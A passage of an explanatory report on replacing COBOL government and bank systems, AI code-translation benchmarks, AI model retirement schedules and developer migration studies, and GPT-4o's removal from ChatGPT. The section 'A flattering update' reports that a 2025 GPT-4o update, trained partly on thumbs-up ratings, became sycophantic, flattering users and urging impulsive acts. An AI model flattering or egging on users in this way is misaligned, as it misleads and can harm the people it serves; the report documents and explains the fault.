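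New Jersey shows why such a count is difficult. The state greatly improved the application process, which was the part of the system that failed most visibly in 2020. Most people now finish the new online application in less than 30 minutes, compared with an average of three hours before. But Larson's column reports that the state has not fully replaced the old system, and Briefly's *COBOL Is the Asbestos of Programming Languages*, a summary of the column, adds that new systems still depend on COBOL mainframes behind them. A programmer who had to change the benefit rules might therefore not call New Jersey's system modern, even though a claimant would.

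The federal government paid for part of this work. In 2021 Congress provided $2 billion to prevent fraud, widen access and speed up payments, and the Labor Department sent teams of specialists to 36 states. The department gave states more than $780 million to carry out the teams' recommendations and the states' own ideas. It encouraged states to replace one piece at a time and test each piece on a small group of claimants, instead of ordering whole new systems that might take a decade.

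In June 2022 the Government Accountability Office added unemployment insurance to its list of high-risk federal programmes. A year later Congress took back half of the $2 billion. A grant scheme specifically for new technology shrank from $600 million to $200 million. On 22 May 2025 the Labor Department began writing to states to demand the return of unspent money. The Century Foundation expects states to abandon projects already under way. Two of the people who wrote its report had helped run the programme, so they are not neutral, but a state that cannot pay to finish a replacement has to keep the old system running in the meantime and pay the people who still understand it.

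## Replacing COBOL: past migrations and AI translation

Besides rewriting the code, a state that can afford to replace its COBOL unemployment system has to make sure the new program produces the same decisions as the old one. Nordqvist (2026), in *COBOL still runs critical business systems*, points to the decades of business rules and data links that have built up around such programs.

### What a migration involves

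Programmers first work out what the old program does by reading the code, comparing it with the law and any surviving manuals, and asking long-serving staff about cases that fit neither. Then they move the data. An old record may be a single row of characters in which positions 31 to 36 hold a date of birth, with two digits for the year. Somebody has to work out what each position means, decide whether "25" means 1925 or 2025, and check that no claimant's record was lost in the move.

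Next, a careful state runs both systems on the same claims. The old one keeps paying people, and staff investigate every difference between the results. This is expensive because the state pays for two systems and has to change both whenever the law changes. Delays add to the cost. Keeping one old student-aid system longer than planned cost the US Department of Education an estimated $26.5 million or more, according to GAO's *Information Technology* (2025), which identified the 11 federal systems most in need of replacement.

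When the results match, the state switches over, either all at once or a few offices at a time. A gradual switch takes longer, and the two systems have to share data in the meantime, but fewer people suffer if the new one fails. The state also needs a way to return to the old system, which gets harder every hour because the new system keeps recording payments that the old one doesn't have.

### A rounding rule that changes

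Suppose a state pays claimants half their average weekly wage, and its COBOL program stores the result in a field with no room for cents. COBOL drops digits that don't fit unless the programmer adds the word ROUNDED, so the program rounds every benefit down to a whole dollar. Nobody wrote this rule down, and it exists only because of the field's size. Because the field holds whole dollars, a programmer or an AI model translating the code into Java might round to the nearest dollar instead.

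| Average weekly wage | Half the wage | Old program pays | New program pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600.00 | $300.00 | $300 | $300 |
| $612.40 | $306.20 | $306 | $306 |
| $613.00 | $306.50 | $306 | $307 |
| $613.90 | $306.95 | $306 | $307 |

The new program runs without an error message, and a tester who tried only the first two wages would find nothing wrong. About half of claimants would get an extra dollar a week, and few would complain. With 100,000 claimants, the state would overpay by about $50,000 a week, or $2.6 million a year.

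A comparison on a few hundred real claims would expose the difference. Even with a good translation, the state's lawyers and managers would then have to decide which program was right. If the law requires rounding down, the new program is wrong. If it requires rounding to the nearest dollar, the old program has underpaid people for decades and the state may owe them money.

### TSB's weekend switch

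TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved almost everything to a new computer platform in one weekend in April 2018. It had belonged to Lloyds Banking Group until 2014 and was still using Lloyds' platform. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of British banks, investigated what went wrong. Its *Final Notice* (2022) describes the Lloyds platform as stable, and TSB could have stayed on it until 2024. But the Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB in 2015 and planned to move it to a new version of Sabadell's own platform by the end of 2017.

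TSB set the switch for 5 November 2017 and planned the tasks backwards from that date. It later acknowledged that the date had been "based on very little information". In September 2017 TSB postponed the switch. It publicly promised a new date of early 2018 almost a month before its board approved the revised plan. The work soon fell behind again, and TSB departed from its own testing plans to keep to the schedule.

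One of those departures concerned the new platform's two data centres, which were to serve customers at the same time so that one could carry on if the other failed. TSB had planned to test them working together. In the last weeks, Sabadell's IT company, SABIS, proposed testing only one, and TSB's IT department agreed informally. The department did not document the decision or refer it upwards, because it did not think the change created a risk. The board then considered a 972-page memo that recommended going ahead.

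The customers' data transferred successfully, but the platform failed almost immediately. Customers had trouble using online, mobile and telephone banking, and all 550 branches had problems. Worried customers kept trying, which further overloaded some services. The PRA traces the faults mainly to configuration, capacity and coding. Errors in how the two data centres worked together cut off customers' online sessions, and the test that TSB skipped might have revealed some of them.

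TSB could not realistically return to the Lloyds platform, so it had to repair the new one while customers were using it. Some online services improved greatly within three days, but other problems lasted until December. By the second week the bank had received more than 33,000 complaints, over ten times the usual number, according to the law firm Freshfields. Fraudsters used the confusion to trick customers. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2022) puts the compensation TSB paid at £32.7 million. Finextra puts the bank's costs from repairs and compensation at £366 million and reports that the chief executive lost his job.

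In December 2022 the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how banks treat customers, together fined TSB £48.65 million. The Bank of England said the fines would have been £69.5 million without a discount for settling. The PRA found that TSB had never formally and fully assessed whether SABIS could build and run the platform. TSB had instead relied on a letter from SABIS, parts of which stated good intentions about unfinished work. In April 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620.

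TSB was moving to another bank's software, so it did not have to translate Lloyds' code. But even a perfect translation of COBOL can fail in the same way, because comparing old and new code would not reveal a badly configured data centre or a system with too little capacity for its users.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs began replacing its hospital records system one site at a time in October 2020. It paused in April 2023, after five medical centres, because clinicians and veterans said the new system fell short of expectations. Users at those five sites were still generally dissatisfied in 2025, according to GAO, but the staged rollout let the department stop before the problems reached the rest of its hospitals.

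### The federal systems

Some federal agencies have completed migrations. In 2019 GAO listed a 34-year-old system at the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the government's workforce, among the ten critical systems most in need of modernisation. The office says it completed the work in September 2024, and there was no public failure like TSB's. GAO withholds the system's name because the information is sensitive, so outsiders cannot easily check how well the replacement works. Successful migrations also attract fewer investigations, which is probably one reason the most detailed accounts describe failures.

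The other two completed systems, at the Small Business Administration and the Department of Defense, were 17 and 14 years old in 2019. All four systems that were over 40 that year were unfinished in February 2025. They included a 45-year-old system at the Social Security Administration, which expected to need at least two more years, and a 51-year-old one at the Treasury, due in 2028. The Department of Health and Human Services expected to finish its 50-year-old system in 2035. Ten systems are too few to show that age caused the delays, but the pattern is what one would expect if old code accumulates undocumented rules.

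The Treasury's plans for the two tax-processing systems on GAO's 2025 list were incomplete. The plan for the 59-year-old system did not cover what would happen to it once its replacement was ready. Both tax systems run on hardware no more than a year old, so buying new machines has not solved the problem.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) stores individuals' tax data in the Individual Master File. The file's age prevents staff from seeing a taxpayer's account in real time. In January 2023, GAO reported that a third of the IRS's applications were legacy software, 25 to 64 years old. GAO made nine recommendations, and the IRS agreed with all of them but had implemented none by April 2025.

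The IRS has trouble shutting down old systems as well as building new ones. By December 2023, it had chosen 107 legacy systems to retire but had no specific plan for shutting down 105 of them, according to the Treasury's tax inspector general. An agency that builds a replacement but leaves the old system running has to maintain both.

Modernization has also been slow to produce the expected savings. Congress set up the Technology Modernization Fund to help agencies replace old systems, and agencies expected 24 of its projects to save about $756 million. By December 2023, GAO could find only $14.8 million in savings, or 2% of that amount. Some of the projects were probably too recent to have saved much.

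Insurance Journal reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who learned COBOL at college in 1980, has repeatedly called for an overhaul of such systems. The government has good reason to want cheaper translation, given the reported price of the Social Security overhaul.

### Promises about AI

Some companies expect AI to make this work much faster. PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco’s 98% Rewrite* reported in November 2026 that Cisco, which makes networking equipment, planned to replace nearly all its legacy code within two years by giving one or two engineers an unlimited AI budget.

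The research firm Gartner is much more pessimistic. It predicts that more than 70% of mainframe exit projects begun in 2026 will fail to deliver their intended benefits because organisations overestimate the AI tools (reported in Davison, 2026, *Overestimating GenAI will see mainframe exit projects fail*). Gartner sells advice to the organisations it is warning, and its figure is a forecast too. A project that misses its intended benefits can still produce a working system.

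In September 2026 IBM released COBOL Elevate for z/OS, its mainframe operating system, to help customers improve their COBOL programs without abandoning them. Nordqvist sees the product as part of a move towards gradual modernisation. It also suits IBM, which earns money as long as customers stay on its mainframes.

### What the tests measured

*COBOL-Coder* (2026) tested AI models trained specifically on COBOL. The better of its two models produced Java that compiled, meaning the computer accepted it as a valid program, in 97.9% of cases, but only 83.9% of its translations also passed their tests on the first attempt. About one in seven of the programs that compiled was therefore wrong in some way, like the benefit program with the rounding fault. At an 83.9% pass rate, a system of 1,000 such programs would contain about 160 faulty translations. Even if each translation had a 99% chance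 of being right, about ten would probably be wrong, and the state would have to find them.

*Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026), a study for Factory, which sells AI coding tools, tested how well AI agents maintain code in COBOL, Fortran and other older languages. There were 44 tasks that no model solved, and 31 of them were in COBOL. Agents did best at fixing bugs in an old version of Java. Factory attributes this to error messages that showed the agents what was wrong, but a program that calculates a benefit a dollar too high produces no such message.

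Those results date from April 2026, and newer models are better. In October, OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* introduced a test in which a model must translate a COBOL program into another language without changing its behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that documentation is often incomplete and that the programmers have often left. *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test* (Smith, 2026) reports that the newest models mostly passed. Smith considers translation only half the challenge and says the real test is business logic, exact arithmetic and behaviour in daily use. OpenAI designed this test for models it sells, so an outside evaluation is more useful.

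Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) tests how well AI models can rebuild a working program in another language. Each model worked on a computer with no internet connection. Vals AI then ran hidden tests on the result and gave no credit for copying expected answers or wrapping the original program in new code. On 29 October, Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked first, passing 69.83% of the hidden tests on average. Each attempt cost about $46 and took 3 hours 20 minutes.

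Thirty of the 40 original programs were in modern languages, and the other ten were COBOL programs for conversion to Java. Vals AI did not give a separate COBOL score, but its weighting makes it possible to calculate one. COBOL counts for a quarter of the total, and Sonnet 5.5 scored 69.8% on the modern programs, so its COBOL score was:

(69.83 − 0.75 × 69.8) ÷ 0.25 ≈ 70%

The same calculation gives about 70% for more than a dozen other models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored only 37.5% on the modern programs and cost less than $1 per attempt. It gives about 60% for Claude Fable 5.1 and about 40% for Claude Fable 5. Since there were ten COBOL programs, the most likely explanation is that many models passed nearly every test on seven and almost none on the other three. Those three may have been unusually difficult, or their tests may have been faulty. Vals AI has since replaced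 this version of the benchmark with one that has revised tests.

If this reading is right, AI can already translate some complete COBOL programs accurately for a few dollars or less. But Vals AI reported that on migrations of modern programs, only Claude Fable 5 ever passed every hidden test, and it did so on 6 of 120. A model can have a high average score and still produce no program that an agency could use without repairs. The COBOL programs may have been easier than real ones, because Vals AI built some of them for the benchmark, without the decades of alterations found in a system like Wisconsin's.

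These tests measure how well AI translates code. They don't cover moving the data, running the old and new systems together or handling a full load of customers, and none continued until an organisation switched off its old system. Completed migrations with published times, costs and error counts would be much stronger evidence.

### Whether translation was the main obstacle

*Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) explains that whether an old and a new program always give the same answer is undecidable, which means that no single method can settle the question for every pair of programs. Existing tools can prove that two programs match in particular cases, but they cannot handle the large differences between COBOL and Java. Experts can compare the two versions by hand, but this takes too long for a large system. The paper also found that AI models were unreliable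 for judging translations, partly because they often lacked information about the IBM software that COBOL programs work with, though this gap may be smaller in newer models.

AI should make testing cheaper too. An agency can run millions of past claims through the old program, record the answers and check whether the new program produces the same ones. AI can write extra test cases, investigate the differences and try again overnight. This is an advantage over writing new software, which has no working example to copy. Comparing the programs would quickly find the rounding fault and might uncover rules that no employee remembers.

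Past claims don't cover everything, however. A rule for a rare kind of claimant may not have applied since the agency began keeping usable records. AI might notice the rule in the code, but a person still has to decide whether the law requires it. The agency also needs to test the whole system at full scale, with real connections to banks and employers. TSB planned part of such a test but dropped it for lack of time, even though it was spending heavily on the project.

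Cheaper translation therefore removes a large obstacle, especially for agencies that cannot find enough COBOL programmers. For a small program with good records and few connections, it may remove the main one. For a tax or pension system, the slowest part is likely to be gathering enough evidence for a manager to approve the switch. Managers have good reason to be slow, because regulators and the public will blame the agency if payments stop. The PRA fined both TSB and its chief information officer, even though another company had built and operated the platform.

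## Routine retirement of AI models

A state can put off replacing a COBOL benefits system for decades, but a company that builds on a hosted AI model has to switch models on the provider's timetable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have retired dozens of model versions since 2024.

Anthropic retires old models to free capacity for new ones, according to its *Model deprecations*. A hosted model occupies expensive chips even when few customers use it. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI justified a large round of retirements in 2026 as a way to improve reliability and make it easier to choose a model.

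### Notice periods and earliest dates

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and three months for image models and specialised variants. It can retire a preview model with as little as two weeks' notice. It can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. The company emails customers who are using the model, and programs can now look up the shutdown date through the API. Some customers may also be able to keep a model after general access ends by buying dedicated capacity, which is much like extended support.

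OpenAI has not always given six months' notice. On 14 October 2026 it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions on 14 January 2027, 92 days later. These appear to be ordinary, generally available models, and OpenAI gives no safety or compliance reason on its page for the shorter notice. At least one user complained on OpenAI's developer forum that the company had not given the required notice. GPT-5 got exactly six months' notice and is due to shut down on 11 December 2026.

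Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Its notices in the first half of 2025 ran for about six months, but every one since December 2025 has run for 60 to 62 days. For each current model, Anthropic also publishes an earliest retirement date, about a year after release. For Claude Fable 5.2, that date is 9 November 2027. A model can remain available after its date has passed. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached its date on 15 October 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as fully supported in early December. A company that adopts a new Claude model can therefore count on about a year of use, while one that stays with an older model may have only two months to move.

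Anthropic has also committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make past models available again at some point. If it keeps the weights, it could run a retired model again, so retirement need not be permanent. In the meantime, customers' requests to a retired model still fail.

Google publishes an "earliest" shutdown date when it releases a stable model. In December 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* gave June 2026 as the earliest date for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both were still running in September, when Google limited the 2.5 models to customers already using them, whom it would continue to serve "until further notice". This was a sensible compromise, because existing applications kept working and no new ones could depend on the old models. It may not last long. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects companies' announcements,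 lists a Google notice of 1 December about upcoming retirements and automatic routing involving Gemini 2.5.

Automatic routing sends requests for an old model to a newer one. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, with an introductory price that was supposed to last until the end of the year. On 8 October it declared the model obsolete and began routing requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Applications kept running, but on a model that their developers might never have tested, and without an error to alert them to the change.

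### The shutdown of 23 October 2026

On 22 April 2026, OpenAI gave customers 184 days' notice that it would retire 11 model versions on 23 October, along with customers' customised copies of several models. The list included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, o1, o3-mini, o4-mini and the first version of GPT-4o.

OpenAI's announcement contained mistakes. A copy of the email in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* includes a correction that one model, which many search tools use, would not be retired. A developer pointed out that another model on the list had already been retired in March. To prepare, customers first had to work out which models OpenAI meant.

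The October shutdown very probably happened on time. In *Fim de uma era*, Batista (2026) reported four days later that OpenAI had switched the models off, although the article relies on OpenAI's published list and describes no test. By mid-November, OpenAI had removed the models from its list of upcoming retirements. OpenAI's *Changelog* has no entry for the shutdown, but it often leaves out retirements. Thread titles on the company's forum in the month after the shutdown don't mention a delay, although several are complaints about later shutdowns.

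However, OpenAI's own lists are not conclusive. In August the company listed one speech model as shut down on 23 July, then in November listed the same model as available until 6 January 2027. Either OpenAI had decided to keep the model available or one of the lists was wrong. A developer's list in *Deprecation notice* gives a coding model's shutdown date as 16 January 2026, with a note that the model still worked on 20 January. OpenAI's page now gives 12 February.

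Cloud companies that host the same models can set different retirement dates. Anthropic's dates do not apply to Amazon Bedrock or to the Claude service that Google manages. Microsoft planned to retire GPT-4o on 31 March 2026 for customers with standard deployments and moved the date for other deployments to 1 October, according to *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* from Change Radar, a service that tracks such changes. That looks like a postponement of up to six months for some customers, though Change Radar gives neither the previous date nor the reason. One customer asked on Microsoft's support site whether the retirement of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which followed a separate timetable, would also stop his application. Only Microsoft's March retirement would stop it.

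Buying a model through a cloud company doesn't reliably give customers more time. Microsoft's March date was more than nine months before OpenAI's own shutdown of the two remaining versions of GPT-4o. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer found that dates differed even within Google, where the model had a shutdown date of 20 October 2026 on one service and no announced date on another.

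### When developers migrated

The best evidence of what happens to applications comes from GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched it for commits, which are saved changes to a program, each with a short explanatory message. Kim found 22,555 commits from 2024 to September 2026, in 17,703 projects, that mentioned a retired model or service together with words such as "migrate" or "shutdown". Kim matched 5,139 of them to official retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. For the 3,933 of these that concerned models already shut down, Kim could compare the date of the change with the date of the shutdown.

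Automatic matching makes mistakes because a programmer may mention a retired model while updating a list or correcting documentation. Two researchers in Kim's group so independently read 300 of the matched commits, 50 from before and 50 from after shutdown for each provider. They judged only 62% to be genuine migrations, and false matches were generally more common before the shutdown.

False matches from before the shutdown make developers look better prepared than they were. In the raw data, 72% of matched commits came after the shutdown. If 70% of those late commits were genuine migrations, but only 40% of the earlier ones were, about 50 late and 11 early migrations would remain out of every 100 matched commits, and the late share would be 82%. Kim corrected for false matches separately for each provider and also arrived at 82%, with a margin of error from 79% to 84%.

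The estimate was 89% for Anthropic, which mostly gave about two months' notice. It was 66% for OpenAI and 64% for Google, although Google's figure is much less certain because so many of its matches were false.

Kim describes these late changes as coming after the applications had started failing, but the hand-checked commits only partly support this. Among genuine migrations after a shutdown, 40% were repairs to a live application, 45% were planned changes with no fault mentioned, and 14% were updates to tidy lists of models. Some applications were not in use at the time, and others may have stopped using the old model before the programmer removed its name. Some programmers must also have left real faults out of their commit messages. On these figures, roughly a third of all migrations clearly repaired something that had broken, and the true share is probably higher.

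Some shutdowns almost certainly caused a rush of repairs. In the week after each of three Claude models was shut down, developers made 25 times as many migration commits as in a typical week before it. Many other repairs took much longer. Of the changes made after a shutdown, only 27% came within a month and 55% within three months.

Some developers may not have known that anything was wrong, because in 8% of the genuine migrations the application had hidden the error. One program for identifying dog breeds was designed to keep running when the model failed, and it did so by answering "Golden Retriever" for every dog.

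### Whether longer notice helps

OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing its Assistants API, and only 13% of migrations away from it came after the closure. Kim concludes that, of the provider's policies, notice length is the most clearly associated with whether applications break. Results for individual retirements are less consistent, as these examples show, though their figures have not been reweighted.

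| Model or service | Notice in days | Migrations after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o Realtime preview | 234 | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

The Assistants API is hard to compare with the other retirements in the table. It was a service for building applications on OpenAI's models, and developers had to rewrite code to leave it, which probably made them plan ahead. It also closed on 26 August 2026, about a month before Kim's searches ended, so many late migrations had not happened yet. If 27% of its late changes came within a month of the shutdown, as in the whole sample, its final share of late changes would be about 36%, still much lower than for any other retirement in the table.

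Kim estimates that giving 2.7 times as much notice cuts the odds of a late migration by about three quarters. If 89% of migrations were late with 60 days' notice, about 67% would be late with 160 days. But the shortest notices were all Anthropic's and the longest all OpenAI's, so differences between their customers could explain part of the effect. A year's notice probably helps a good deal, though the evidence that six months is better than two is weak.

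A retirement date may also have less effect if it is postponed. Kim reports that Google first planned to close Gemini 2.0 Flash on 31 March 2026, then postponed this to 1 June. Developers made between 23 and 29 migration commits a week from February to July, with no rush around either date. Google's release notes give the June date in an entry dated 18 February, before the postponement Kim describes, though Google may have edited the entry later.

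### Code that names the model

In 94% of the migrations, developers changed the program's own code. Kim takes this to mean that they had written the model's name directly into the program instead of keeping it in a separate settings file. In about a quarter of cases, they had to change it in three or more files. This takes minutes if somebody knows where to look, but the program can't use another model until somebody edits and releases it.

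Some developers use a layer of software that lets one program call several providers' models. Only 3% of the migrations were in code that already had such a layer, and 70% of those still came after the shutdown. Kim found 85 projects that had been through at least two retirements. They were late 73% of the time on both the first and the later ones, but they fixed their code sooner on the later ones, after a median of 22 days instead of 45.

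Of the migrations that named a new model, only 8% moved to a different company, while another 16% added a second provider alongside the first. In *Deprecation notice*, one developer threatened to switch to Mistral or to open-weight models. Kim's data suggest that developers who make such threats usually stay, perhaps because the provider's recommended replacement is the easiest to adopt.

These figures come from public code, which includes many hobby projects and experiments. They don't cover private software such as a bank's payment system, which may have staff assigned to watch for retirements. Yet popular public projects were no better prepared than those with no stars, so the problem is not confined to neglected hobby code. Kim also could not count projects that never migrated, or those whose programmers switched models without naming the old one. Including the projects that never migrated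 would make the results worse, because those applications may have stayed broken.

### Why a new model is not a drop-in replacement

Migrating to a new model often requires changing only the model's name. For an application that only sends prompts (the written instructions that accompany a request), the median change added six lines of code. But the new model may respond differently to the same prompt.

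Kim cites *PromptBridge* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), which found that accuracy can fall substantially when developers reuse a prompt on another model without adapting it. *Prompt migration* (Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) is a case study of the software company Tursio, which had to rework its prompts when OpenAI retired a version of GPT-4 and again when it retired GPT-4.5, even with a year's notice for the first retirement and three months' for the second. A prompt can contain years of small corrections for one model's quirks, much as COBOL programs contain rules for forgotten cases, and nobody may remember which corrections still matter.

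The new model may also reject settings that the old one accepted. One common setting, temperature, controls how much a model's answers vary, and developers often set it low to make the answers more predictable. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature. Anthropic removed the setting from the October 2026 version of its API, and Google announced in July that it was phasing the setting out. An application that still sends the setting can therefore fail even after its developer has updated the model's name. Anthropic advises developers to guide the model through the prompt instead, which means more rewriting and testing.

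Test scores can also hide what researchers call item-level regression, in which the new model fails on cases that the old one handled correctly. Xu and Wu's *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), another study Kim cites, found this in migrations between commercial models. Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort customer letters. The old model sorts 900 of 1,000 test letters correctly and the new one sorts 920. The new model may have corrected 60 old mistakes and made 40 new ones. If most of those 40 letters are complaints about rejected claims, the insurer has a serious problem despite the better score.

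OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests through the old and new models and compare the answers, speed and cost. Casey and colleagues (2026) propose a more formal procedure for choosing a replacement and adapting the prompts. Either approach is much easier before the shutdown, because afterwards a developer can no longer query the old model and has to rely on saved answers. In October 2026, someone on OpenAI's forum was looking for old outputs from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Only 4.5% of the commit messages in Kim's study mentioned a set of tests for comparing models. OpenAI also scheduled its testing service, Evals, to close on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move to another product.

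The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. In August 2026, OpenAI told GPT-5 users to move to GPT-5.6 Sol. By November it was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol. A customer who had tested GPT-5.6 Sol could still switch to it, but it would already be out of date.

Customers with fine-tuned models have more to lose. A fine-tuned model is a copy trained further on the customer's own examples, and OpenAI retires these copies together with the original. Kim found only 62 migrations away from fine-tuned models, and the median one added 693 lines of code. One customer in *Deprecation notice* objected that many people had spent disproportionate amounts of time on their fine-tuned models. They may not be able to repeat that work at OpenAI, because the company will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs through its self-service platform on 6 January 2027.

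AI can do some of the migration. In Kim's study, 43% of the matched commits credited an AI coding assistant, and OpenAI suggests asking its own assistant, Codex, to move a project to the new model. As with COBOL, this reduces the work of changing the code, but somebody still has to decide whether the new model's answers are good enough.

### How quickly customers leave

Most of a model's customers may have stopped using it before the provider retires it. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured how quickly model versions lose revenue. They used weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models from almost every major company. They multiplied the amount of text each version processed by its listed price, then calculated each version's share of the marketplace's revenue.

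Zhang and colleagues' main result concerns 62 frontier versions, which ranked in the top tenth of available models for capability when they launched. They measured each version's decline from four weeks after launch, to give developers time to adopt it. Twelve weeks after that starting point, the median version had lost half its share of revenue. It had lost three quarters after 20 weeks, and after a year it kept about 4%. Newer models from other companies took about four fifths of the lost share.

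Providers typically announced a version's retirement 11 months after its release and stopped serving it after 16. GPT-5, 16 months old in December 2026, is typical. By the announcement, the median version had fallen to about a fortieth of its peak share. A provider therefore gives up little business when it retires an old version, which helps explain why it can keep to the retirement date. It would give up much more by withdrawing a frontier version a month after launch.

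The result varied by use. For programming, which made up half of the classified use, a frontier version's share halved in nine weeks. For role-play, where the model speaks as a character, halving took about seven months. For translation, the share didn't decline. Programmers have an obvious reason to want the most capable model. Translation customers may find an older model good enough, and role-play users may be attached to the way a character speaks, but these explanations are guesses.

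An old model can also lose share without doing much less work. Total revenue on the marketplace grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year. Among frontier versions still on sale after a year, the median one brought in about 8% less revenue than before, or 39% less under a different definition of frontier. Customers had added a lot of new work and given most of it to newer models, while a fair amount of the old work may have stayed with the older ones.

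These findings differ from Kim's, probably because the two studies observed different customers. On OpenRouter, rival companies took most of an old version's share, while only 8% of the migrations in Kim's GitHub data changed provider. OpenRouter's buyers can switch models by changing one line of text, and many choose the service for that reason. Kim's retirement data also capture the developers who were still using a version, or at least still had its name in their code, around the time it closed. Most of those who switch readily had already left by then.

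Zhang and colleagues warn that the buyers in their data care more about price and capability than the rest of the market does. The data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts, and the economists expect those that have tested and approved a particular version to switch models more slowly. Ordinary users of a provider's own chatbot probably switch at least as fast as the buyers in the data, because the provider usually changes the default model for them. A hospital or insurer that spent six months approving one version could still depend on it when the retirement notice arrives, and under Anthropic's current practice it would then have about 60 days to approve another.

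## GPT-4o: removed, restored and removed again

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, announced its return about a day later, and removed it again on 13 February 2026. Neither removal affected the API, so most developers could keep using the model. The objections came mainly from people who talked to it directly.

GPT-4o came out on 13 May 2024. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other except the original. Many users had never chosen GPT-4o and saw it as the same thing as ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, points out that ChatGPT's menu of models was so confusing that many people stayed with the default.

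### A flattering update

OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o without changing its name. It released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness during GPT-4o's first year in ChatGPT. Another update, which reached all users on 25 April 2025, made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the model also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse.

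The fault came from training, in which OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them using several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The update did well in OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

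By Sunday 27 April OpenAI knew it had a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company withdrew the new version within about five days of starting to release it. The previous version was ready to take over, and users had had little time to get used to the new one.

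### The first removal

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT without advance notice. Old conversations opened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took questions on Reddit, where people complained that GPT-5 was colder and had broken their routines. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that several said they had cancelled their subscriptions, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how many did. On 8 August Altman announced that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* dates the announcement to Sunday 10 August, but Willison copied Altman's Reddit post minutes after it appeared on the 8th. By 12 August every paying user could select GPT-4o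 again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

Some people probably wanted GPT-4o back because GPT-5 was malfunctioning. GPT-5 relied on an automatic switcher to choose which variant answered each question, and the switcher was out of order for part of the launch. Altman said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users. Free users, who were almost certainly the large majority of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, never got it back after the August removal.

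### What users depended on

Some users had built working habits around GPT-4o. Willison quotes one who used it for creative collaboration, role-play and long conversations, and who found GPT-5 different enough to interfere with that work. Altman conceded that suddenly removing models people depended on in their workflows had been a mistake.

Other users missed the model's tone or felt they had lost a companion. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, one user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. OODA Loop's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved* reports that another user, Estrella, credited the model with helping him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. Forbes reported that some autistic users relied on it to sort out their feelings and put them into words, and 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese account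 of the campaign, repeats this.

People have formed similar attachments to other models. Five days before the GPT-5 launch, about 200 people in San Francisco held a mock funeral for Anthropic's Claude 3.

Attachment to a model is an unusual obstacle to switching. A person who found GPT-4o comforting may be unable to say what the new model should do differently and, unlike a state with a COBOL system, cannot pay someone else to do the migration.

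### The Keep4o movement

People campaigned on the social network X to keep GPT-4o, using the hashtag #keep4o. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag, excluding replies and reposts, from August 2025 to March 2026. The posts were in 38 languages and came from 6,270 accounts. Wu wrote a set of categories, tested and revised them on sample posts, then used GPT-4o mini to apply them to the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify.

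About 40% of those posts gave a reason for keeping the model. A post could count towards two reasons, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Conversational style and quality of answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
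| Wider social or ethical value | 25.2% |
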